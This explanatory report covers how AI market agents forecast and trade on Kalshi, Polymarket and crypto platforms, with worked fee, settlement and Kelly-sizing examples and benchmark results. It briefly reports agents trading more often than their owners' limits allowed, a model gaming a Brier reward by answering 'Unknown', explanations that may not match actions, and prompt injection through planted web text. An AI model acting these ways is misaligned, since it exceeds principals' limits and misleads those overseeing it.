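# Autonomous agents that forecast and trade on markets: how they are built and how they are kept within their task

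## What is a market agent, and what does it mean to bound one?

A market agent is a program that uses an AI model to forecast events or place orders on a market without a person making each decision. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The orders can be for shares, options, cryptocurrency or contracts on future events. The person or firm whose money the agent uses is its principal. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which states what to do, with what money, in which markets and within which limits.

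Much of the public research on such agents concerns prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on whether something will happen. Two large ones are Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) puts trading volume from January 2024 to March 2026 at $28.4 billion for Polymarket and $24.4 billion for Kalshi.

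### The agent's loop

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, which run in a loop. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop with real money, giving six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi.

Every 15 to 45 minutes, the program around the model fetched current prices, credited any contracts that had paid out, and assembled a text listing the model's cash, open positions, recent gains and losses, and the markets on offer. The model reasoned over this text and could call tools by producing structured requests, which the program carried out. These tools let it search the web, keep notes, and buy or sell. Before an order went to the exchange, ordinary code checked that the account could pay for it and that no more than 15% of the account's value would be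 in one market. The program then recorded the result. A language model keeps nothing between runs, so the agent's memory is whatever the program saves and shows it the next time.

Programs have traded on exchanges for decades. Traditional ones follow rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as "if the price falls 2% below its average for the past month, buy 100 shares". Such a program reads numbers in a fixed format, and its programmer can list the conditions under which it will trade. A market agent also reads news articles, the small print of a contract and its own notes, and nobody has written rules for what order it should place after reading a given article.

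An agent may also place different orders when given the same input. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, replayed 416 recorded trading situations to several leading models. They could not tell the models apart by the quality of their decisions, but some model families were much more consistent than others. Engineers can check a rule by reading it, but they have to run an agent more than once to learn what it will do.

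### Who runs them

Some commercial products combine the two designs. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers automate trades on Kalshi, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*. The customer describes a strategy in words, and the AI turns it into fixed rules. Once the customer approves the rules, they run as ordinary code, so the AI uses its judgment when the strategy is set up, not at each trade. The broker Robinhood also offers accounts for customers' agents.

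In cryptocurrency markets, users have handed more of the decision to agents. Barton and colleagues describe a 21-day tournament in early 2026 in which people funded 3,505 accounts with real money and an AI model traded each one, choosing about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or observe. In the summer of 2026, a successor platform had roughly 100 agents active at a time, most of them paper trading (trading with pretend money at real prices).

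How much of the trading on prediction markets comes from AI agents is unknown. Most of the widely circulated figures for the share of bots on Polymarket come from firms that sell trading agents. A better count is available for Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down within a short period. In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, Armani (2026) used blockchain records from February and March 2026 and counted an address as a bot if it had made at least 1,000 trades over at least 10 days. Bots accounted for 55% of volume in five-minute contracts, 62% in fifteen-minute ones, 45% in hourly ones and 31% in longer ones. Armani works for Dune, a company that sells such data, though the method is public. The count is based on how often an address trades, so it cannot distinguish an AI agent from a simple rule-based script. It also cannot show how many people are behind the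 bots, because one person may use several Polymarket wallets and several people may share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out.

Kalshi's public trade reports don't include user identifiers, but the exchange gave researchers its own records for the 2024 US election. Using those records, Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume. The records cover about a month, so these traders averaged over 150 trades a day. That pace suggests many of them used automation, but it is not evidence that they used AI.

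### One contract from purchase to payout

An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. Every contract has a Yes side and a No side. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange can create a pair of contracts and give each trader one side.

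Kalshi and Polymarket both match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose an agent is considering a contract on whether a bill will become law by the end of the year. The highest standing offer to buy Yes (the bid) is 34 cents, and the lowest standing offer to sell it (the ask) is 40 cents. The 6-cent gap is the spread. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* uses these same prices to explain that the site would display the midpoint, 37 cents, but someone buying immediately pays 40 and someone selling immediately receives 34. The same book also serves the No side, because a bid of 34 cents for Yes amounts to an offer to sell No at 66.

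The agent buys 100 Yes contracts at the ask, for $40. It also pays a fee, because its order executes immediately against someone else's standing offer. Polymarket calculates the fee as

fee = C × rate × p × (1 − p)

where C is the number of contracts and p the price. The rate for political markets was 0.04 under the schedule that applied until November 20, 2026, which makes 96 cents here. The formula charges most for contracts near 50 cents and very little for near-certainties. An earlier schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC has the same form with a rate of 0.07, or $1.68 for this purchase. On Polymarket a trader whose offer waits in the book pays no fee, while Kalshi's *Fees* notes that some of its markets charge for those orders as well.

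The agent has now spent $40.96. What it gets back depends on when and how the position ends:

| How the position ends | Money back, after fees | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sells at once, at 34 cents | $33.10 | −$7.86 |
| The bill becomes law | $100.00 | +$59.04 |
| The bill does not become law | $0.00 | −$40.96 |

The first row shows that an agent that buys and then changes its mind loses a fifth of its stake, even without any news. If the price rises first, the agent can sell at a profit without waiting for the outcome. On Kalshi, it would sell by buying No. Zhang and colleagues explain that the exchange then pairs the agent's Yes and No contracts and releases a dollar for each pair.

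Settlement is the official decision on how the event turned out, and the payment that follows. Under Polymarket's rules, anyone can propose the outcome of an ordinary event market by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute the proposal. One dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, so a contested settlement takes four to six days. The contract's written rules, not its title, decide the outcome. An agent that correctly predicts that the bill will pass can still lose if the rules require a signature by December 31 and the bill is signed on January 2. Kalshi can split the payout between the two sides when missing data make the outcome impossible to determine, under a rule filed with the CFTC.

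The buyer of an event contract can lose at most the price plus fees, and knows that sum before ordering. Someone who buys a share with cash has the same protection, but the share has no payout date and no upper limit on its value. A trader who borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, can lose any amount, because the price can rise without limit. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. The buyer can lose only what the option cost, but someone who sells the right to buy shares they don't own can lose any amount.

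Leverage, holding a position larger than one's own stake, raises the danger further. Kalshi now offers perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price that never expire, and it forcibly closes a customer's position when the collateral runs too low. Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 positions on the successor platform and found a median leverage of five times, at which a 20% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. Forced closures ended only 3.2% of the positions but made up 74% of the gross losses. The same limit per order, such as $100, therefore allows very different amounts of risk in different markets.

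### Forecasting and trading

A trading agent risks money on the probabilities it forecasts, but even a good forecast may not offer a profitable trade. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the bill passes at 39%, which is above the displayed price of 37 cents. Buying Yes costs 40.96 cents with the fee, so the agent would lose about 2 cents per contract on average even if its forecast were exactly right. At these prices and fees, any forecast between about 33% and 41% means that buying either Yes or No would not be profitable on average. If the agent's forecast is 50%, its edge, the expected profit per contract after fees, is about 9 cents. The agent could instead post its own offer at 37 cents and wait, but nobody may accept it, and the traders most eager to accept may be those who know that the bill is in trouble.

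A trader also has to be right where the market is wrong. Crane and Strumpf compared market prices in the 2024 presidential race with forecasts from well-known polling models. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the models between 0.241 and 0.252. A trader who bet on Kalshi according to any of the models would have lost money in every group of presidential contests. This was one election, and the outcomes in its states are closely related, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to beat a busy market than of how good polling models are in general. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi's contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, the model from FiveThirtyEight, a polling-analysis site, beat the market with a score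 of 0.192 against 0.241, and a trader who followed it would have made money.

Even the share of winning bets is a poor guide to profit. In the Polymarket part of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one model won 71.4% of its settled bets and lost 1.85% of its money, while another won 10.5% and roughly broke even. The numbers of trades were small, but the win rate needed for a profit always depends on the price paid. Contracts bought at 10 cents need to win only a little more than one time in ten, while those bought at 80 cents must win more than eight times in ten. Profit also depends on the size of each bet and on trading costs. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, tested simple trading agents on replayed historical Kalshi order books and likewise found that fees and losses at settlement could make an agent that ignored them unprofitable.

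### Goal, actions and information

Bounding a market agent means keeping its trading within the mandate. The principal can bound the goal the agent pursues, the actions it can take and the information it uses. Each of these bounds can fail while the other two hold.

Zhang and colleagues instructed their models to maximize profit, a goal that suits a benchmark but may not suit every principal. For example, a firm that will lose business if the bill becomes law may want Yes contracts as insurance, and will gladly pay slightly more than they are worth on average. An agent instructed to maximize profit won't buy them whenever the price looks fair. It leaves the firm uninsured, even though it stays within its order limits and reads only public news.

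An agent with the right goal and sound information can still send a ruinous order. It might confuse the number of contracts with the number of dollars, or repeat an order because the exchange's confirmation got lost. Limits on actions are meant to prevent such errors. Besides its 15% cap, the Prediction Arena software rejected any purchase the account could not cover and any call to a tool outside an approved list.

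Whether a setting works as a limit depends on how the designers built the system. On both platforms that Barton and colleagues studied, users set their agent's trading frequency with a slider and described its strategy in words. In the tournament, the slider's lowest setting kept trading rare even when users insisted on it in their instructions. Agents with such instructions traded in 3.95% of their turns, compared with 1.51% for those without. On the successor platform, the written strategy routinely overrode the slider, and agents traded far more often than their owners had set.

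An agent's goal and orders can both look normal even when it is acting on bad information. A stranger can plant text on a web page that the agent treats as an instruction or as trusted fact, which is called prompt injection. An employee of the principal can give the agent a confidential document that it may be illegal to trade on. Even an accurate display can steer an agent without anyone intending it. On the successor platform, agents saw a short list of cryptocurrencies and other assets that included the three biggest gainers. Barton and colleagues estimate that agents were 1.75 times as likely to pick an asset that just made the top three as one that just missed it, although the two were in much the same market state. The list did not change which assets the agents were permitted to trade, which numbered about 100.

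The order for 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents looks the same to the exchange whether it came from a careful forecast, a planted article or a leaked vote count. Code can check the order's size and price before it goes out, but the order does not contain the reasons for it, so the principal needs a record of what the agent read and did to examine them. Zhang and colleagues kept such a record, including every search query, note, tool call and reasoning transcript. The transcripts call for some caution because an agent's written explanation may not match what it did. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend keeping structured logs of the agent's decisions alongside its explanations.

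## What does it take to build an agent that forecasts and trades?

To place a sensible trade, an agent has to choose a market, read its settlement rules, gather evidence and produce a probability. It then corrects that probability, combines it with other forecasts, compares the result with the price, and decides how much to stake and what kind of order to send. Afterwards it checks its account and saves notes for the next cycle. Some of these steps need a language model, while ordinary code can do others more reliably.

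A forecasting agent's results depend on both its model and the software around it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) reviews eleven analyses of the forecasting tournaments Metaculus runs for people and bots. In the early tournaments the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots built on the newest models finished in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly all the entrants Metaculus surveyed used one of the newest models, and the top five bots beat simple bots running the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good surrounding software is worth around nine months of model progress.

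*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research a question independently, a supervisor model looks into their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the final forecast. The system does not place trades. On ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.1110, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. Alur and colleagues also tested most of the parts separately to measure how much each one contributes.

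### Choosing markets and reading their rules

A builder can give the agent a fixed list of markets or let it search the exchange. Zhang and colleagues did both in Prediction Arena. On Kalshi, their models chose from 29 series of markets in areas such as weather, politics and cryptocurrency. On Polymarket, the models could search the exchange by keyword, category or trading volume, and filters removed markets with too little activity. Alur and colleagues applied a similar filter to their test questions, dropping markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. When a market has little trading, the displayed price may apply to only a few contracts, and an agent that buys more than that has to pay a higher price for the rest.

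Searching many markets also makes an agent more likely to trade on its own errors. Suppose an agent forecasts 500 markets and trades the ten where its probability is furthest from the price. Those ten will include many of its worst errors, because a misread rule or a missed news story also produces a large gap. An unusually large gap is therefore a reason to check the rules and the evidence again before betting more.

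The agent has to forecast how the contract will settle, which is not always the same as whether the event will happen. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) describes the settlement steps on Polymarket, where a contract can settle as Yes, No or 50–50. A 50–50 settlement pays each side 50 cents, so an agent that paid 95 cents for a near-certainty would lose 45 cents per contract. If a contract would otherwise pay a dollar, a 2% chance of a 50–50 result lowers its value by 1 cent.

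*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models had limited ability to tell from a Polymarket contract's rules whether traders would dispute its outcome. They were much more reliable at judging a dispute once it had begun. A cautious builder will therefore exclude types of contract that have caused disputes before, rather than count on the agent to notice vague wording.

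According to Metaculus, bots also make the simpler mistake of treating an open question as already decided and submitting a near-certain forecast. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking the market's status.

### Gathering evidence

A language model's knowledge ends at a cutoff date, often many months before the question it has to answer. Earlier forecasting systems had the model write a few search queries at the start, then gave it the results. In the AIA Forecaster, each copy of the model chooses its next search after reading what it has found so far. On ForecastBench, the system scored 0.123 without search, 0.117 with a few fixed queries and 0.114 with this step-by-step search. Both search scores are from the better of two search providers.

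Search made a much larger difference on current events. Alur and colleagues ran the system on open markets in August 2025 and evaluated its forecasts on the 64 that closed within days. It scored 0.100 with search, close to the market's 0.111. Without search it scored 0.361, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

The evidence is less clear on which search tool to use and how much to search. In Alur and colleagues' test, one search provider beat the other whether or not the queries were fixed, but Metaculus compared providers over three tournament seasons and found no consistent winner. Bots that used more sources tended to score higher, though this may be because skilled builders use more sources. Among the six models in Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues found no link between the amount of research and the results.

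Search also makes it hard to test an agent on past events, because the results can contain the answer. When Alur and colleagues asked a search tool about a company's shares as of July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025, from a live display on a web page. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and removing every suspicious response barely changed their score. But the open-weight OpenAI model they tried appeared to beat all the others until they found that 17% of its queries had leaked later information. Those leaks affected 57% of the questions.

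*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of leak from a second, in which the outcome was in the model's training data. Either kind can make a losing strategy look profitable until someone trades real money on it.

### Turning evidence into a probability

A simple agent adds each search result to a growing text and gives a probability at the end. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, instead had the model fill in a short form after every step with the current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. On the Brier Index, which restates the Brier score on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better, the form added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Murphy's program also kept every submitted probability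 between 2% and 98%. Such caps limit the damage from a misread question, since one confident mistake can lower the score by more than many confident successes raise it.

**Calibration.** A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Alur and colleagues found that language models stay too close to 50%, for example giving 60% to an event whose real chance is around 85%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant:

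ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. The formula turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Alur and colleagues took the constant, about 1.73, from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than the supervisor did, but it makes a forecast worse whenever the original is on the wrong side of 50%.

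Other teams have had mixed results with Platt scaling. Metaculus found that it improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, while Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Bridgewater researchers, reports that it made GPT-5.1's forecasts slightly worse. A builder therefore needs to test the correction on the agent's own settled forecasts, and again after changing the model.

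**Combining forecasts.** A model can give quite different answers to the same question, depending on what it finds in each run. Averaging several runs helps because the Brier score penalizes large errors heavily. Two runs that answer 0% and 100% have an average score of 0.5, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the AIA tests, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average forecast of ten runs scored 0.1140. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

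A model asked to combine the ten forecasts did worse than their mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. Alur and colleagues' supervisor has the narrower job of listing the points on which the runs disagree, searching for facts that could settle them, and proposing a new probability. The system uses this probability only if the supervisor reports high confidence, and otherwise keeps the mean. This brought the score to 0.1125. Murphy's similar supervisor, which was given the runs' reasoning but not their probabilities, did worse than the mean. The evidence for averaging is therefore stronger than the evidence for supervisors. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every run makes, so Metaculus recommends mixing models from different developers.

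Forecasts for related questions can also contradict each other. An agent might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%, which is impossible. A trading program could then treat both contracts as profitable even though at least one forecast must be wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs. When they left out the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7%.

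### Training a model on what happened

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast, using real outcomes as the reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, took news articles published up to a certain date and generated questions about what would happen after it. Their model, Qwen3-32B, read only the earlier material and gave a probability. A separate model that never saw these forecasts used later news to determine the outcome. The reward was the log score, a proper scoring rule:

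reward = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A forecast of 90% gets a reward of −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. A forecast of 60% gets −0.51 or −0.92. A model that estimates a 70% chance of the event gets the best average reward by answering 70%.

The model made four attempts at each question. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward and makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. A poor forecast may score well by luck on any single question, so the method needs many questions. After training on 5,120 of them, the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A version about seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. The starting score was hardly better than answering 50% every time, which left a lot of room for improvement.

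Small choices in the reward can have large effects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to answer about 50,000 questions in its own words and state its confidence in each answer. When the reward was the Brier score alone, in about 40% of cases the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy.

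Many versions of GRPO also divide each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can teach the model the wrong probability. Suppose the right probability is 80%, and the model answers 75% in half of its attempts and 85% in the other half. The Brier scores of the two answers differ by 0.04 if the event happens and by 0.16 if it does not. Dividing by the spread makes both differences count equally, which removes the larger penalty for overconfidence. By the paper's formula, training would then push the model towards about 94%. In the paper's experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was correct. This fault is easy to miss in a test of accuracy, but it matters a great deal to a trader whose bets depend on the size of the gap between forecast and price.

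Ye and colleagues also trained the model to search. They used *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past events and shows the model only the news available on each date. The model trained on 1,028 Polymarket events and forecast most of them on several dates. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a version of the scale that runs higher because it adds up the errors for every possible answer. To see where the gain came from, they gave the same articles to the trained and untrained models, and the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It still scored 0.035 better when neither model had articles, so more than half of the 0.06 came from giving better probabilities in general. The rest probably came from making better use of the articles. The articles that the trained model chose improved other models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016.

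If an agent is rewarded based on outcomes, the feedback arrives late and lucky guesses are rewarded along with good ones. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses rewarding the agent for meeting a written list of criteria for good research instead. This gives feedback immediately, but someone has to choose criteria that lead to better forecasts.

### From a probability to a stake

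The market price is itself a forecast, and often a better one than the agent's. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, where it scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

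A builder has to decide whether to show the model the market price when it forecasts. In Alur and colleagues' tests on a smaller set of market questions, showing the price improved the score from 0.085 to 0.075. But a forecast made this way already incorporates the price, so averaging the two afterwards counts the price twice.

Suppose a Yes contract costs 60 cents plus a 1-cent fee. The agent has $10,000 in its account, and its final probability is 66%. The full cost is 0.61 per contract, so the edge is 0.66 − 0.61 = 0.05, or 5 cents.

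The usual way to size such a bet is the Kelly rule, which picks the stake that makes the account grow fastest over many bets. Let p be the probability, c the cost including the fee, and f the share of the account to bet. Each dollar staked buys 1/c contracts. If the event happens, the account is multiplied by 1 + f(1 − c)/c, and if it does not, by 1 − f. The average growth rate per bet is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − c)/c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

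Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(1 − c)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(c + f(1 − c))

and solving for f gives

f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

In this case f = 0.05 / 0.39, or about 12.8% of the account. That is $1,282, enough for 2,101 contracts. The agent gains about $819 if the event happens and loses about $1,282 if it does not. If its probability estimate is right, the average profit is about $105.

If the true probability is 58%, the same bet loses an average of 0.61 − 0.58 = 0.03 dollars per contract, or about $63 in all. An error of eight percentage points is not unusual. Platt scaling with the constant √3 turns an average forecast of 59.5% into 66%. Without this correction the agent would not have bought, so the entire edge may come from a constant that does not suit the model.

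The Kelly formula treats the agent's probability as exact. Builders allow for errors in that probability by betting only a fraction of the Kelly stake, often a half or a quarter. The table shows the growth rate per bet for different true probabilities when the agent's estimate is 66%.

| Stake | True probability 66% | 63.5% | 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly, 12.8% of the account | +0.53% | −0.01% | −1.19% |
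| Half Kelly, 6.4% | +0.40% | +0.13% | −0.45% |
| Quarter Kelly, 3.2% | +0.23% | +0.10% | −0.19% |

In the middle column, the agent is right to buy, but its edge is half as large as it believes. At full Kelly, its account does not grow. Half Kelly gives up only a quarter of the growth when the forecast is right, and the account still grows when the edge is half as large. If the true probability is 58%, the bet is unprofitable at any stake.

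Averaging the forecast with the price is another way to allow for error. With the weights that Alur and colleagues found for busy markets, the 66% forecast becomes 62%. The edge shrinks to about 1 cent and the full Kelly stake to about $250. Those weights come from one forecaster and one set of markets, so another agent would need its own.

Kelly betting can lose money on average even when the forecaster is more accurate than the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes. The market puts them at 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecaster at 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market, but a Kelly bettor who trusts the forecast gets back an average of 72 cents for each dollar spent. Gu and colleagues propose making the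 number of contracts on each outcome proportional to the gap between forecast and price, and selling where the gap is negative. They prove that this is profitable on average whenever the forecaster has the better expected Brier score and the market can absorb the orders at little cost. The method makes money in the example. It guards against losses from a flawed forecast but is not designed to maximize profit.

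Both rules are short formulas, so ordinary code can apply them once the model has produced a probability. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends separating research from sending orders. The code also has to account for positions the agent already holds, because two contracts on the same election can amount to one large bet. Fixed loss limits are a further safeguard and apply whatever the formula's result.

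### Placing the order, and testing how it would fill

An agent can buy immediately from the standing offers or post its own offer and wait. Arora and Malpani's instructions to their language-model trader list Kalshi's fee rate as 7% for immediate orders and a quarter of that for waiting ones. At a price of 60 cents, the fee formula gives fees of about 1.7 cents and 0.4 cents per contract. The 1.3-cent difference would be a quarter of the edge in the worked trade.

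Buying immediately has another cost when the order is large. There may be only 500 contracts on offer at 60 cents, with the next ones at 61 and 62. Each extra cent removes a fifth of the expected profit on the contracts it applies to, so a contract bought at 65 cents has no expected profit. Setting a limit price prevents purchases above that price, but may leave part of the order unfilled.

Waiting orders are harder to test on past data. Suppose the agent offers to buy 100 contracts at 60 cents and joins a queue behind orders for 500 contracts. If good news arrives after traders have sold only 300 contracts at that price, the market rises to 70 cents and the agent has bought nothing. If the news is bad, sellers fill the whole queue, the price falls to 50 cents, and the agent has lost $10 on its 100 contracts. A simulator that fills every order when the market reaches the order's price would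 record a $10 gain in the first case, which the agent could not have made.

Many studies of trading agents assume that every order fills completely at the closing price, according to *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026). This assumption can skew comparisons between strategies, because those that trade often pay realistic trading costs more often. The study therefore tests twelve strategies in the same simulated markets under six sets of assumptions about how orders fill.

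Arora and Malpani built PredictionMarketBench to make such tests more realistic. Its replay charges a fee each time an order fills and can queue waiting orders behind earlier ones. The first release contains four episodes from Kalshi in January 2026, covering the price of Bitcoin, the high temperature in New York, college football and a professional football game. Three traders started each episode with $1,000 and could act every five minutes.

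| Trader | Contracts traded | Total result | Result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Language model (GPT-4.1 nano) | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Fixed rule (Bollinger Bands) | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

The fixed rule buys when a price is well below its recent average and sells when the price is well above that average, mostly through orders that wait to be filled. The language model lost almost as much per contract as the random trader and traded 25 times as many contracts, despite instructions to be conservative and trade only with a clear edge.

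Arora and Malpani do not list fees separately, but under the formula, a 7% rate caps the fee at 1.75 cents per contract, so the language model paid at most about $36 in fees. The rest of its loss must have come from paying the spread and from contracts that settled against it.

These results are weak evidence of how good the three strategies are. GPT-4.1 nano is a small, older model, and the fixed rule made $64 of its $67 in the Bitcoin episode. The replay is also a limited test because the recorded traders cannot react to the agent's orders and the simulator leaves out delays in sending them.

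### Checking the account and keeping notes

After an agent sends an order, its records may no longer match the exchange's. The order may have filled only in part, a contract may have settled, or the program may have sent an order twice because a confirmation was lost. Zhang and colleagues compared every balance and position with the exchange's records after each cycle. They valued open positions at the bid so a wide spread did not make the account look larger than it was.

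Simple faults can outweigh the gains from a better forecasting method. Metaculus cites a leading bot that lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error, and about 150 more by failing to answer ten questions. Two thirds of the prize winners in its autumn 2025 survey had reviewed their bots' output by hand, and several had caught errors in units or dates that way.

Notes carry the agent's reasoning from one cycle to the next. Prediction Arena limited the size of these notes and also showed the models a summary of recent wins and losses. Such a summary can mislead when only a few contracts have settled, because the results may be mostly luck.

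Tests so far have not shown that longer memories improve forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained one version of their model to carry a notebook from date to date and another to start fresh each time. The version with the notebook scored 0.630, slightly worse than the other's 0.626. They suggest this is because the training did not reward notes that helped later forecasts. Murphy compared an agent that kept its full search history for a question with one that kept only its latest summary and search result. The agent that kept less did somewhat better on 92 questions, though the difference could be due to chance.

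A trading agent needs a record of why it opened a position and what would make it sell. It can reasonably keep this record in notes, as long as the program gets cash, positions and prices from the exchange at the start of every cycle.

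## How accurately do these agents forecast, and do they make money?

The best forecasting agents are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on questions that settle within weeks or months. There is much less evidence that they are more accurate than market prices, as a trader needs them to be. In one real-money trial in early 2026, all six agents lost between 16% and 31% of their Kalshi accounts in eight weeks. Some newer agents have made profits, but the evidence comes from small trials and individual success stories.

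### Accuracy against skilled people

ForecastBench draws half of its questions from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The top AI system came from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The institute calls parity likely rather than certain because a test that finds no difference does not prove that none exists. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

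Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected eight days later in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. The institute therefore has to use statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts, and it agrees that this becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves accuracy. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

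Metaculus runs contests against a current human team. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Their opponents were the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. As Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared the results:

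score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores since the contests began:

| Contest | Bot team's score |
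|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 contests was small enough to be due to chance. In spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so the professionals may still have been modestly better. They were also stronger individually. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large wins in Metaculus's earlier contests as evidence that people were still ahead, but the 2026 results weaken that argument.

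In September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, considers such placings weaker evidence than results from a strict head-to-head contest.

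Forecasters in these contests predict whether something will happen. A conditional question is about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). A trading agent needs such estimates to judge whether several of its positions could fail together.

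### Accuracy against the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the market before the correction. The superforecasters' result rests on 57 settled market questions, on which their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

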